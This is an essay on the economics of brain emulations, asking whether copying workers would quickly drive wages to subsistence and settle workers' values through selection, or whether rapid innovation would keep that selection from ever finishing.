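# Would rapid technological change keep an economy of brain emulations far from selection equilibrium?

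## Copyable workers and the two claims about their economy

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being. Most people who write about the idea, often under the name of mind uploading, ask whether the model would be conscious or would still be the same person. A few economists and philosophers start instead from the fact that an emulation would be a file that could be copied. Anyone who had the file of a good worker and enough spare hardware could create a thousand more workers with the same skills.

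These writers mostly expect competition among the copies to determine quickly both what emulations earn and which kinds of minds remain. The contrary view is that new technology would keep changing which minds earn most, so selection among them would never finish.

### What an emulation would be

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They call a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Employers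 of copied workers would care about this difference because they would be paying for a person's judgement in situations that no diary covers.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have so far built models of the whole fruit-fly brain that reproduce known circuit dynamics, but that simulations approaching the human brain in size still use simplified biophysics.

The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, likened brain emulation to moving a program onto a new type of computer. A programmer can do that without understanding the program, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Similarly, researchers would need to learn how small units of the brain work (synapses, cells or clusters of cells), but not how those units together produce thought. They would take one brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and simulate all the units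 together. Hanson did not expect the first attempts to go well, because a model that got the hormonal control of emotion slightly wrong would probably go mad.

### Why copying changes a labour market

A firm that wants a thousand programmers today has to find a thousand people, each of whom has spent about two decades growing up and learning the trade. With emulations, the firm could find one very able and hard-working programmer and copy her a thousand times, as the essayist Scott Alexander (2016) put it in *Book Review*. The copies could start work at once. They would share her memories, skills and values, meaning her preferences, desires and moral convictions, and would diverge only as their experiences differed.

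Once workers could be copied, the supply of a skill would depend on hardware, credit and the skilled person's consent, rather than on how many people had acquired it. The cost of training would be paid once and spread over every copy, and Hanson expected trained labour to sell as software does, at a price well above the cost of one more copy, to recover the initial outlay. But where several people with the same skill allowed copying, competition would push their pay down towards the subsistence wage, which just covers the hardware, energy and other costs of running an emulation.

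Hanson acknowledged that even a perfect copy of a good worker would take time to settle into an unfamiliar job, because jobs differ and people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues. He thought a large family of near-identical minds might also do badly in work that depends on fresh ideas. He gave contract law as an example of a field where uniformity could help, since clients would know exactly what they were getting.

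### The scenario in outline

Hanson later developed the idea into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which is the usual starting point for this debate. In its scenario, most emulations are copies of about a thousand people, those best suited to the work. All the copies descended from one scanned person form a lineage, which Hanson calls a "clan". The typical emulation runs at about a thousand times human speed. The economy's output doubles roughly every month, compared with about every fifteen years today. The whole era lasts perhaps one or two calendar years, which a typical emulation would experience as a millennium or two, before something stranger replaces it.

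The monthly figure comes from manufacturing. According to Alexander's account of the reasoning, today's machine shops and factories need roughly one to three months to make machines equal in quantity and quality to the ones they contain, so the whole economy might grow at about that pace if labour stopped being the bottleneck. A 2016 post on the economics site Econlib dismissed monthly doubling as an extraordinary claim for which Hanson had nothing like the necessary evidence. The factory figure shows that equipment can reproduce itself quickly, but not that mines, power stations and planning offices would keep up.

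Hanson expected his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions held, and to at least 10 per cent without that condition. One of those assumptions is that emulations arrive before anyone writes human-level artificial intelligence from scratch. Alexander thought this the weakest part of the book because engineers have usually built their own machines well before they understood the biological equivalents; cars run on combustion engines, not artificial muscle. If he is right, there might be little paid work left for emulations when they arrive. That would undercut the forecast, but the reasoning about copying and competition would still apply to any market for emulated labour that did exist.

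### How selection could act on values

Selection is the change in a population's make-up that occurs when some inherited variants leave more copies than others. It requires that members of the population differ (variation), that copies resemble their originals (inheritance), and that some variants get copied more than others (unequal copying). Selection doesn't require genes, so if copies of a person keep that person's attitudes, it can act on attitudes too.

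In an invented example, two emulated contract lawyers, Ruth and Omar, are equally good at the job. Ruth likes to work fourteen hours a day, while Omar stops after ten because he thinks there is more to life. Clients pay $10 an hour, running one emulation costs $90 a day, and setting up a new copy costs $1,000. Each copy of Ruth earns $50 a day after running costs and can pay for another copy in 20 days. Each copy of Omar earns $10 a day and needs 100 days. If all these earnings go towards new copies, one Ruth and one Omar become 32 Ruths and two Omars after 100 days. The share of lawyers with Omar's outlook has fallen from half to about 6 per cent. The average lawyer now cares much less about leisure, although nobody has changed their mind about it.

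The effect disappears if any one of the requirements is missing. If Ruth and Omar had felt the same about leisure, selection would have had no difference in attitude to act on. If every new copy had formed its attitude at random, Ruth's earnings would have paid for more lawyers, but they would have been no more likely than Omar's copies to share her attitude. And if the law had allowed each lawyer exactly one new copy a year, the profession would have stayed evenly split between the two attitudes.

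Ruth and Omar pay for their own copies out of savings, which is slow. Lenders and employers could compare lineages directly and then copy, keep or drop them, and each time they did this would be a selection round. Hanson expected lenders to seek out the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay.

### The claim that the economy would settle quickly

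Most of the argument for quick settling comes from Hanson's 1994 essay and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Stated as premises, the argument is as follows.

1. A copy can work at once and has the original's skills and values. Hanson stresses that copies need no upbringing, and Bostrom adds that repeated checks against the original could keep errors out.
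2. Copying can outpace the growth of wealth. Bostrom puts the potential doubling time of the population at days or less. For Hanson the limit is how fast factories can build the hardware and how fast someone can find the money.
3. People differ in the pay, hours and risks they would accept, and at least a few capable people would accept very hard terms.
4. No law, tax or agreement among workers holds copying back.
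5. Wages therefore fall, soon, to about the lowest level at which some capable lineage still agrees to further copies.
6. Because copies inherit values, the lineages that gain share bring their values with them, until no available variant would gain any more. That resting state is a selection equilibrium.

The fifth step is better supported than the sixth. Bostrom thinks that with unlimited copying, income could fall to near subsistence "almost instantaneously", though he says this is part of a scenario, not a prediction. He says less about values, remarking that groups that spend resources on anything other than growth would lose ground in the long run, and that with uploads the long run may be quite short.

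Hanson expects values to change quickly at first, as those of the few early uploads most willing to work for little become dominant. After that, he says, values can change only as fast as people change with age or under extreme circumstances. Copying quickly selects among existing attitudes but does not create new ones. Bostrom worries that even if every copy were perfect, learning, enhancement and the exchange of mental parts could still produce types of mind that nobody had planned, giving selection more to act on.

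The premise that nobody restrains copying is political, and Hanson and Bostrom both thought it a fairly safe assumption without worldwide coordination. Hanson argued that a ban in one country would merely let another go first. Bostrom held that only a single authority at the top of the world order could keep such evolution in check.

### The claim that it would never settle

The opposing position is called the moving-target claim here. A search found no text that defends it at length, but parts of it appear in works written for other purposes, including the same two essays by Hanson and Bostrom.

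1. Which values pay best depends on the technology and the tasks of the time. This follows from Bostrom's remark that if technology and social organisation froze as they are, human preferences would probably evolve to fit them, which suggests that continuing change is part of what keeps us from fitting.
2. A population that adapts more slowly than its surroundings change stays ill-fitted to them. Hanson said as much of ordinary humans, whose world in his view now changes "too fast for Darwinian evolution to catch up".
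3. An emulation economy would keep producing new methods and new tasks. Hanson's growth figures suggest the pace. Bostrom describes one such change: firms learn to isolate mental modules, for arithmetic or language, say, and to rent them out, after which a complete human-like mind may no longer be the most efficient worker.
4. These changes alter which values pay, and not just which skills.
5. They come at least as fast as copying can re-sort the lineages.
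6. The sorting therefore never finishes.

In the example of the two lawyers, suppose a new tool takes over the routine drafting on day 100, when 32 Ruths and two Omars are in practice. The remaining work calls for a fresh mind, and clients will pay $16 an hour to a lawyer who has rested, but still only $10 to one who has not. Each Omar now clears $70 a day and each Ruth $50, so Omar's lineage grows faster. But it starts far behind and needs another 200 days to draw level. If another invention brings back the premium on long hours before then, the Omars never catch up, and most of the lawyers in practice during that period will have been the wrong ones for the work.

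In my example, I simply assumed that the tool changed the reward for an attitude and that the next invention came within 200 days. These assumptions correspond to the fourth and fifth premises, and neither Hanson nor Bostrom argues for them in the case of emulations. Someone could accept all the other premises and still expect values to settle, if inventions mostly changed what lawyers needed to know without changing the reward for long hours.

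Rapid growth doesn't establish the fifth premise either. Hanson expects the emulation economy to grow mainly by adding emulations and only secondarily by finding better methods, and an economy can double its output by doing twice as much of the same work. He also drew the opposite conclusion from his own remark about Darwinian evolution, arguing that copying would let evolution catch up with a changing world. But he wrote only that reproduction among uploads might become fast and selective enough to be "comparable" with the pace of change, and a process that is only about as fast as its target can still be far behind it.

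## Subsistence wages and settled values as two separate equilibria

In an economy of emulations, both the pay for each kind of work and the mix of values among workers might settle down. Hanson's 1994 essay treats them together because the same copying changes both. But pay can stop falling while the mix of values is still shifting, and the mix can settle while pay is still high, so an argument for quick settling has to address each separately.

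### How copying brings pay down

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether more people like her exist, and who is offered a copy of herself at someone else's expense. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she would agree if she expected the copy's life to be worth living. That would depend on whether the copy's wages, plus interest on any starting money, covered some minimum standard of living. If wages were well above the minimum, the copy could even start in debt and repay the price of its own brain and body out of its earnings. A real lawyer would probably have feelings about copies. She might enjoy their company, which would lower the income she required before agreeing, and resent their competition, which would raise it.

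Every lawyer who is open to copying has some expected income above which she agrees to be copied. While pay is higher than that, she keeps agreeing, and each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers pay a little. Pay stops falling when it reaches roughly the lowest figure that any capable lawyer will accept. Hanson's argument requires only a few such lawyers, provided there are too many of them to agree to keep pay up.

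Ruth and Omar, the two lawyers from the earlier example, can show how far pay would fall. Each costs $90 a day to run and $1,000 to copy, and Ruth works fourteen hours a day while Omar works ten. Suppose a lender wants the $1,000 back over 1,000 working days, ignoring interest, so a new copy has to earn $91 a day. A copy of Omar can do this if clients pay at least $9.10 an hour, while a copy of Ruth can do it at $6.50. If pay starts at $10, lenders will finance copies of both until it reaches $9.10, and only copies of Ruth after that. Once pay drops below $9, the existing Omars can't cover their running costs. Hanson expected this pattern in general, with many of the original lawyers losing their work even though the number of lawyers had risen, and copies of one person making up a large fraction of the profession.

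The wage that matters here is pay per product, not pay per hour, as Hanson points out in a footnote. A lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast as Ruth could charge twice her hourly rate and still get the work.

Clients might notice little of this until late. A lineage that grows from one copy to a million by steady doubling needs twenty doublings, and after fifteen it still supplies only about 3 per cent of the market. Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014), in *The Invisible Cliff*, found a similar pattern in a model of farmers who settle new land, where a sometimes lengthy period of surplus gives way, after a brief transition, to lasting hardship. A larger founding group shortened the surplus in their model but did not change the length of the transition. Likewise, a lender who started with ten copies of Ruth instead of one would make pay drop sooner, but no more gradually.

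### Where the fall stops

Hanson names two limits at which emulations could stop growing in number and their pay could stop falling. At the "values limit", almost no capable emulation thinks further copies are worth making at the going wage. At the "subsistence limit", any further cut in emulations' standard of living would reduce the value of their output by more than it saved. Subsistence in this sense can include a fair amount of rest and comfort. If Ruth drafts worse contracts without a walk in a virtual park each evening, the walk is part of her subsistence.

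Suppose Ruth won't agree to copies unless each has $21 a day to spend as it likes. A new copy then has to earn $112 a day, so pay stops falling at $8 an hour. This values limit holds until somebody scans Ines, who works the same hours just as well and asks for nothing beyond her costs. Lenders then finance copies of Ines, and pay falls to the subsistence limit of $6.50 an hour.

Hanson thought that if values stayed as they are, the values limit would apply first, since few people who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence today. But lenders would pick out people like Ines, and their copies would lower the wage the typical worker would accept. Over many rounds of copying, he expected selection to favour lineages that got the best long-term return on their money, whether they spent it on copies, new skills or leisure. Lineages too reluctant to copy themselves would become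 less common, and so eventually would those that copied themselves to excess because they liked having many copies.

The wage therefore depends on selection for only one trait, which is how little a lineage will accept for a given piece of work. Ines could be devout or cynical, generous or mean, and the pay would be the same.

### What short-lived skills add to the wage

Constant innovation might hold wages up by making skills go out of date, because somebody would have to keep paying for new training. Hanson gave a fuller account of the wage, which makes it possible to check this, in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from the time when he was still writing his book. He said that the wage for a type of job must fall to the sum of

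- the cost of renting and running enough hardware for one emulation,
- the cost of training an emulation for the job, divided by the number of trained copies, and
- whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that type of job.

He did not explain the extra payoff there. The reason is probably that once two lineages have both paid for training, each can profitably undercut the other until the price falls to the bare running cost, and then neither recovers what it spent. A second lineage will train only if it expects to avoid that loss.

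Training happens once and wages come in year after year, so the cost also has to be spread over the time for which the skill stays useful. If training costs T years of running cost, N copies share it and the skill lasts D years, the wage has to exceed running cost by T/(N × D). Let the training take ten years of running cost, and ignore interest. The premium over running cost is then:

| Copies trained | Skill lasts 50 subjective years | Skill lasts 1 subjective year |
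|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002% | 0.001% |

Leaving out interest makes little difference. If the economy doubled in a month, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience about 83 years in that time. An interest rate equal to the economy's growth rate would therefore be less than 1 per cent per subjective year.

Fast change would thus raise wages noticeably only in small, short-lived trades. For example, ten lawyers might need to master a new financial regulation that the regulator replaces a year later. They would earn double the ordinary wage, but the extra pay would only cover what their lineage had spent on training. In a trade with a thousand copies, shortening the skill's life fifty-fold raises pay by about 1 per cent.

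By the same arithmetic, emulations would probably adapt to new work more readily than people do. Hardly anyone today would study for ten years to use a skill for one year. But if an emulation could be copied a thousand times after training, the ten years of study would be worthwhile for a 1 per cent wage premium.

All this assumes that a rival can train too. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some lineages of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, to control their prices. A lineage that was the only one with a new skill could do this and earn well above its costs. This innovation rent might protect values that competition would otherwise remove, but it would end when a second lineage learned the skill or clients stopped needing it.

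### Why growth need not raise pay

Innovation also makes workers in general more productive, and for the past two centuries pay has risen along with productivity. Whether emulations' pay would also rise depends on how quickly their numbers grow in response. The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth uses up the gains from better technology, and a short calculation shows when this holds.

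Suppose output depends on technology A, on labour L, and on something of which there is a fixed amount X, such as land:

Y = A × X^a × L^(1−a)

Here a is the share of income that goes to the owners of the fixed factor. In a competitive market the wage is proportional to A × (X/L)^a, so better technology raises it and more workers lower it. If technology improves at rate g and the number of workers grows at rate n, the wage grows at g − a × n. Suppose copying speeds up when the wage is above its resting level and slows down when it is below. The wage then stays constant, which requires n = g/a. Output also grows at g/a, so output per worker doesn't change.

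If the fixed factor receives a tenth of income, for example, and technology improves by 7 per cent a month, population and output both double every month and pay doesn't rise. An economy can therefore grow and innovate very quickly while its workers stay close to subsistence.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested a Malthusian model on pre-industrial history. In the model, parents spend a fixed fraction of their income on raising children. When population is steady, each adult raises one child, so income equals the cost of a child divided by that fraction, whatever the level of technology. Better technology should therefore have given a country more people in the long run, but not higher income per person.

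Ashraf and Galor measured technology by the number of years since most of a country's population had taken up farming. They first showed that places with an earlier start had better communications and transport by the year 1000. In 31 countries with income estimates for the year 1500, 1 per cent more years of farming went with 1.34 per cent higher population density but only 0.16 per cent higher income per head. For land that was 1 per cent more productive, the figures were 0.58 per cent and 0.04 per cent. Neither effect on income was statistically distinguishable from zero.

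The contrast is large, but the data are rough. Ashraf and Galor had so few countries that their estimate is still consistent with an income effect of 0.4 per cent for years of farming. The population figures come from a 1978 atlas, much of which is informed guesswork. The income figures may already contain Malthusian assumptions, though Ashraf and Galor reported that their results held up under alternative specifications designed to check this.

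Their test concerns where an economy ends up, and England's history suggests that getting there could take centuries. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from wages and population between 1250 and 1870. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. Both returned to their 1300 levels only around 1630. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real income added 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade, and that before industrialisation it took more than 100 years to make up half of the population lost to a plague. Earlier studies they cite put this half-life at 107 and 431 years.

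When population responds that slowly to income, even modest innovation can keep pay well above subsistence. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity grew about 2 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1800. If land took about half of income, population had to grow by 4 per cent a decade to offset this. Their estimates of the response imply that population would have grown that fast only at 1.6 to 2.5 times the income at which it stood still. *The iron law of wages*, the idea that pay always returns to subsistence, was therefore a poor guide to any particular century. *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* includes a similar caution that climate, migration, disease and war often kept early farming societies far from a Malthusian equilibrium.

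Emulations would respond much faster. If Ruth's copies financed a monthly doubling entirely from their own savings, each would have to save $1,000 in a month, which is about 30,000 subjective days at a thousand times human speed. That would add 3 cents per subjective day to the $90, or about $3.30 if a copy cost $100,000. If factories couldn't build hardware fast enough, clients would bid up its rent, and the extra money would go to the hardware's owners, not the emulations.

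Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more hopeful about the short run. He discusses artificial general intelligence, which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. Such workers could multiply as easily as emulations, and he thinks their growing population might speed up innovation enough to keep wages rising for many years. He argues that innovation must eventually run into physical limits, since growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wages would then fall to subsistence level.

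For emulations, the hopeful phase would need some limit on copying. Otherwise, whenever pay rose above the cost of a copy, copying would increase until pay fell back to that cost. Barnett mentions that physical infrastructure, such as railways, grows slowly. But a shortage of infrastructure makes each extra worker less productive, so it would push wages down.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, raised another kind of instability, constant theft that kept redistributing resources. The commenter suggested that wages might never reach their floor "if forces are sufficiently dynamic" in this way. Theft would change who owned things and might make lenders more cautious, but a copy that could repay its loan would still be worth making.

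The post's summary of Bostrom also shows that low wages need not mean low incomes. If every new mind receives a share of a common pool, population probably grows until each share is small. But if copies can draw only on what their own parents have, a lineage that owns property can live on far more than its wages by making few copies.

### When selection is at rest

Testing whether values have settled requires a different test from testing whether wages have reached subsistence. Suppose lineage i makes up a share p_i of the population and grows at rate r_i, while the whole population grows at rate R. The lineage's share then changes at the rate p_i × (r_i − R), so it rises if the lineage grows faster than the population and falls if it grows more slowly.

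For a given state of technology, tasks and law, the population is in selection equilibrium when three conditions hold. First, lenders, employers and the emulations themselves are free to copy whichever lineages pay best. Second, all existing lineages grow at the same rate. Third, no absent variant that someone could obtain would grow faster if a few copies of it appeared. Someone might obtain a variant by scanning another person, altering an existing emulation or restoring an old backup.

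A wage equilibrium requires much less. Pay for a job is in equilibrium when one more copy would just cover its costs, even if the workers' values are still changing. Suppose Ines and another lawyer, Marta, both accept $6.50 an hour, and copies of each make up half of the profession. After 1,000 days a copy has repaid its loan and has a dollar a day to spare. Copies of Ines save that dollar to finance more copies, while copies of Marta spend it on concerts.

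The demand for lawyers doubles every month, along with the rest of the economy. Saving a dollar a day pays for a copy in under three subjective years, and a month lasts 83 subjective years, so the Ineses can easily fill every new post before a lender is needed. No Marta loses her job, and pay stays at about $6.50, but the Martas fall from half of all lawyers to a quarter after one month and an eighth after two. Wages reached subsistence before this began, but a fondness for concerts is still disappearing from the profession, even though it never cost clients anything.

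Values can also settle while wages are above subsistence. Before anyone had scanned Ines, every lawyer was a copy of Ruth, and every other capable candidate wanted more than $8 an hour. No available variant could have gained share, so values were settled, yet pay was 23 per cent above the subsistence wage. The scan of Ines ended that equilibrium. How long such an equilibrium could last depends on whether the supply of untried candidates ever runs out.

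Ruth's case also shows how a selection equilibrium differs from an evolutionarily stable strategy. In evolutionary game theory, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, it does better than any alternative a few newcomers might try. Hanson suggests that lenders might refuse credit to any emulation if another copy from its family had deliberately defaulted. Repaying loans could then be evolutionarily stable, because a small family of defaulters would soon be unable to borrow. It could be stable even while half of all borrowers were defaulting, since the term describes what would happen if repayment were already common. Ruth's terms had settled without being evolutionarily stable. They held because nobody had yet found a cheaper lawyer, and they would not have lasted once someone did.

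Selection can also continue while the mix of values holds steady. If 1 per cent of contented lawyers grow tired of long hours every year, and lenders replace a fifth of the tired ones each year with fresh copies from an archive, the tired lawyers level off at just under 5 per cent of the profession. The mix then stops changing because lenders remove tired lawyers as fast as others tire, which biologists call a balance between mutation and selection. If lawyers stopped tiring, the tired share would fall to zero. Such a balance is a likely outcome for emulations if, as Hanson expects, values go on drifting with age after the first rush of copying.

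Sometimes a mix is steady because selection cannot act, as under the law of one new copy a year for each lawyer. The even split between Ruths and Omars would then not be evidence of which of them competition would favour, and it would start to shift once the legislature repealed the law.

Because selection equilibrium holds only for a given state of technology, an invention can end it without changing anyone's values. The invention may affect wages much less, since they can return to the cost of a copy as soon as there are enough emulations suited to the new work. Hanson's (2012) talk on the emulation economy, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, describes the period "once things have settled down a bit". This is a normal simplification in economics, but it assumes that inventions would leave values enough time to settle.

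## How fast an emulation economy would change, measured against copying

An economy that doubles every month changes quickly by the calendar. For a worker who lives through 83 years between one doubling and the next, it changes slowly. So one person can call an emulation economy rapid, another can call it stable, and both can be right, if they are using different clocks. Four clocks matter here:

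- Calendar time governs factories, harvests and anything else that emulations cannot hurry.
- Subjective time is what emulations experience. For a typical emulation in Hanson's scenario it runs a thousand times faster than the calendar.
- Economic doublings measure how much the economy has grown, however long that took.
- Selection rounds count how often lenders or employers re-sort the lineages.

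Selection can respond to an invention only when a round takes place, so the number of rounds between successive inventions is what matters for values. The other three clocks help us calculate that number.

### Hanson's case for a stable world

In his talk *The Age of Em*, which shares its title with his book, Hanson explained why he expects emulations to run at about a thousand times human speed. If they ran much more slowly, their jobs would change soon after they had trained for them. At ordinary human speed, a forty-year career would span 480 monthly doublings. If they ran much faster, they would notice delays when talking to one another. A person takes about a tenth of a second to react, which is roughly how long a signal takes to go round the earth. At 16 times human speed, colleagues would have to be within about a thousand kilometres of each other to not notice the delay. By the same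 arithmetic, at a thousand times human speed they would have to be within about 15 kilometres, the width of a city.

Employers could therefore offset some of the effect of faster change by speeding up their workers. The cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, so a subjective hour of thought costs the same at any speed. If inventions started to arrive twice as often, employers could double their workers' speed and give them as much experience between inventions as before, provided the workers all moved to within 7 or 8 kilometres of each other.

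Hanson rounds the 83 subjective years between doublings up to a century, which would require a speed of 1,200 times human speed. Today the economy doubles about every 15 years, so someone who works for 45 years sees it double about three times. An emulation with a century-long career would see about one doubling. In his blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson argues that early training could then stay relevant for a whole career. He expects minds to grow too rigid after about a century of experience, when slightly younger versions with slightly newer training would replace them.

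The era would last one or two calendar years, during which the economy would double 12 to 24 times. Hanson has described the era as seeming like "several millennia", which his figures don't quite support. Three thousand subjective years would take three calendar years and 36 doublings, and in the talk he was unwilling to project more than about 20. Even the shorter era would be long for its inhabitants, who would experience it as one or two thousand years and see as much growth in that time as our economy would produce in 180 to 360 years.

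Hanson also expects much of this growth not to change how work is done, since it comes "less by innovation, and more by em population growth". He explains why in *Brain emulation economies the next stage of human development* (2015). Today we can build machines quickly but cannot add skilled workers as quickly, so each extra machine adds less, and growth depends on better machines. Factories that made emulations could produce workers along with machines.

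Other economists agree that this kind of growth needs little innovation. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed models of an economy in which machines can do all the work. In the simplest model, machines and people substitute perfectly for one another, and output is

Y = A × K + B × L

where K is the stock of machines, L the number of people, and B the output of each person. A is how many machines one machine can build in a year. If A stays fixed and people save a constant share of income, the machines multiply and output grows exponentially without any new invention. Emulations would count as machines here, because factories make the hardware they run on.

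Natural resources complicate this, because when their supply is fixed, output grows at the rate of technological improvement divided by their share of income, as in the earlier Malthusian calculation. Trammell and Korinek put that share below 5 per cent today. At 5 per cent, an economy that doubles monthly needs its technology to improve by only 3.5 per cent a month, or about 0.04 per cent per subjective year. In developed countries, the technology that makes workers more productive has improved by about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution. The two measures of technology are not quite the same, but the difference is far too small to explain a fiftyfold gap.

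In his blog post, Hanson allows for more innovation by supposing that better methods account for half of the growth. Better methods alone would then double output every two months, or every 167 subjective years. That is about 0.4 per cent per subjective year, still only a fifth of the rate we are used to.

### How long a selection round would take

Hanson's 1994 essay contrasts copying emulations with human reproduction. He notes that per-person wealth has risen for only a few centuries, or about a dozen generations. At today's growth rate, the economy doubles nearly twice in a generation, so human reproduction allows roughly one round of selection for every two doublings. Copying would remove that limit, and emulations could multiply as fast as factories could make new hardware.

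Factories make hardware more slowly than emulations can be copied, as the two lawyers from the first section show. After the new drafting tool arrived, Omar's lineage needed 200 subjective days to catch up with Ruth's, which is under five hours at a thousand times human speed. By then the 34 lawyers would have become more than 65,000. One small profession might find hardware for that, but the whole economy could not grow by the same factor, because its hardware takes a month to double.

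If lenders used only new hardware to change the mix, a lineage that got none of it would lose half its share every month. But the mix can change much faster if owners of existing hardware switch lineages. An owner who rents computers to Ruths can switch the same machines to Omars as soon as Omars can pay more. The length of a round then depends mainly on how long it takes to find out which lineage does the work better.

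For some jobs, switching to a different lineage would take almost no time. Hanson describes a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself every morning, each to do a two-hour job. His clients could choose a different lineage every subjective day, or about 30,000 times per doubling of the economy. A firm that reviewed its staff once per subjective year would do so every nine calendar hours, or 83 times per doubling.

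Other qualities take longer to show. A lender who wants to know whether a lawyer will still be content after forty years of contracts has to wait forty subjective years, and only two such waits fit into each doubling. Hanson thinks emulations could run at up to a million times human speed, at which forty years take 21 minutes, so the lender might be able to test a fast copy instead, at the same cost per subjective year. But the copy's clients and colleagues would have to be simulated or equally fast, so the test would show how the lawyer behaves among such people, and a clever lawyer might guess that it was a test.

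Frequent rounds of selection also have no effect when the candidates don't differ. Once the first rush of copying has selected among existing attitudes, new ones arise only as individuals age or adjust to hardship. Those changes take subjective time, and 83 years is less than one full career.

Hanson suggested two things that might make copies diverge faster. He wrote that identical twins who grow up together differ more than those who grow up apart, so a member of a million-copy family might try harder to be different, in values and in other ways. Somebody could also try drugs or torture on copies that all started from the same state, and keep whichever result suited them. Hanson did not advocate this, but he thought someone would do it if it worked. These methods would produce more variety in each career, but they would not much shorten the time it takes a person to change through ordinary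 experience.

### Whether copied researchers would speed up discovery

Hanson's case for stability depends on innovation staying modest, but employers could copy researchers as easily as lawyers. In his post he describes an extreme version of this objection, about emulations working on artificial intelligence. A million copies of a researcher a hundred times better than average, each running at a million times human speed, would replace a thousand ordinary researchers. Research effort would rise a hundred-billion-fold, and three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

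Hanson replies that, where people have measured it, useful progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers than in proportion to it. But the square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, which would still compress three centuries of progress into about eight hours.

His point about cost is stronger. A copy that runs a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so the team would use as much hardware as a trillion emulations at human speed. The economy would have to grow a great deal before anyone could spare that much for one project. If a more affordable team supplied a million times today's research effort, square-root returns would make progress a thousand times faster by the calendar, and three centuries of progress at today's rate would take under four months. But the emulations would live through 300 years in that time, so progress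 would seem as fast to them as it does to us.

Hanson also argues that doubling researchers' speed would produce far less than double the useful innovation, because most innovation happens outside formal research. But in an emulation economy, the engineers and managers who make those practical improvements would run faster too. If everyone in a field that needs only thought ran a thousand times faster, they would make the same discoveries in a thousandth of the time, and additional copies would speed discovery further. The post's forecasts have not held up well either. Hanson extrapolated past rates to estimate that artificial intelligence would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield, and a commenter has since written that the post "has aged badly".

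Discovery might slow down because the easier ideas come first. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones built this into a growth model in which knowledge grows steadily only if the number of researchers keeps growing. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, including Jones, found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* illustrates the mechanism with a toy model in which each step of technological progress takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the one before. If the number of inventors doubles every century, society advances one step per century. If it doubles every 50 years, society advances two steps per century. If the number stops growing, each step takes twice as long as the last.

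In this model, the pace of progress depends on how fast the number of inventors grows. If copied inventors doubled every month along with everyone else, society would climb one step a month, or one per 83 subjective years, a little faster than the original model's one step per century. Progress would also speed up at the start, when employers first moved a large share of emulations into research, but this burst would fade because each step would take twice as much effort as the last.

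Experiments that run on calendar time would slow research much more. A clinical trial that follows patients for a year would last a thousand years for the emulations waiting for its results. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect abundant artificial researchers to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. They think advanced AI would likely bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and that even this may be an understatement. For humans that would be ten times today's pace. But a decade is 10,000 subjective years for emulations at the usual speed, so they would see technology change a hundred times more slowly than we do.

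Hanson points out that emulated researchers could make up for slow experiments by spending more on equipment, if money can replace time in their field. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI developers can substitute researchers' work for computing power. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes. In another model, which allows for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, they are strong complements, and extra researchers achieve little without extra computers. The data are too limited to show which model is right. If the second model applied to emulations, research could not grow faster than the stock of equipment. The copied researchers would also compete with their own experiments for computers.

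Recent growth models differ on the overall effect. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which advances in one field help others and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, where growth tends towards infinity. Emulations could take over research in every sector, which would strengthen both loops. The six-year figure does not carry over directly to an emulation economy, because the simulation follows current trends in AI, not an economy that already doubles every month.

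Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links", the essential tasks that improve slowly, restrain such explosions. In this paper, which they call preliminary, they estimate from American data that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Emulations would remove the weak links that exist because a job needs a human mind, but not those that exist because concrete has to set or cells have to grow.

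Innovation might also become unprofitable if it is too rapid. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *Economics of AI* points out that inventors may need a temporary monopoly to recover their costs. If so, inventions have to come far enough apart for each to do that. Copying doesn't remove this limit, although cheaper research would lower the costs inventors need to recover.

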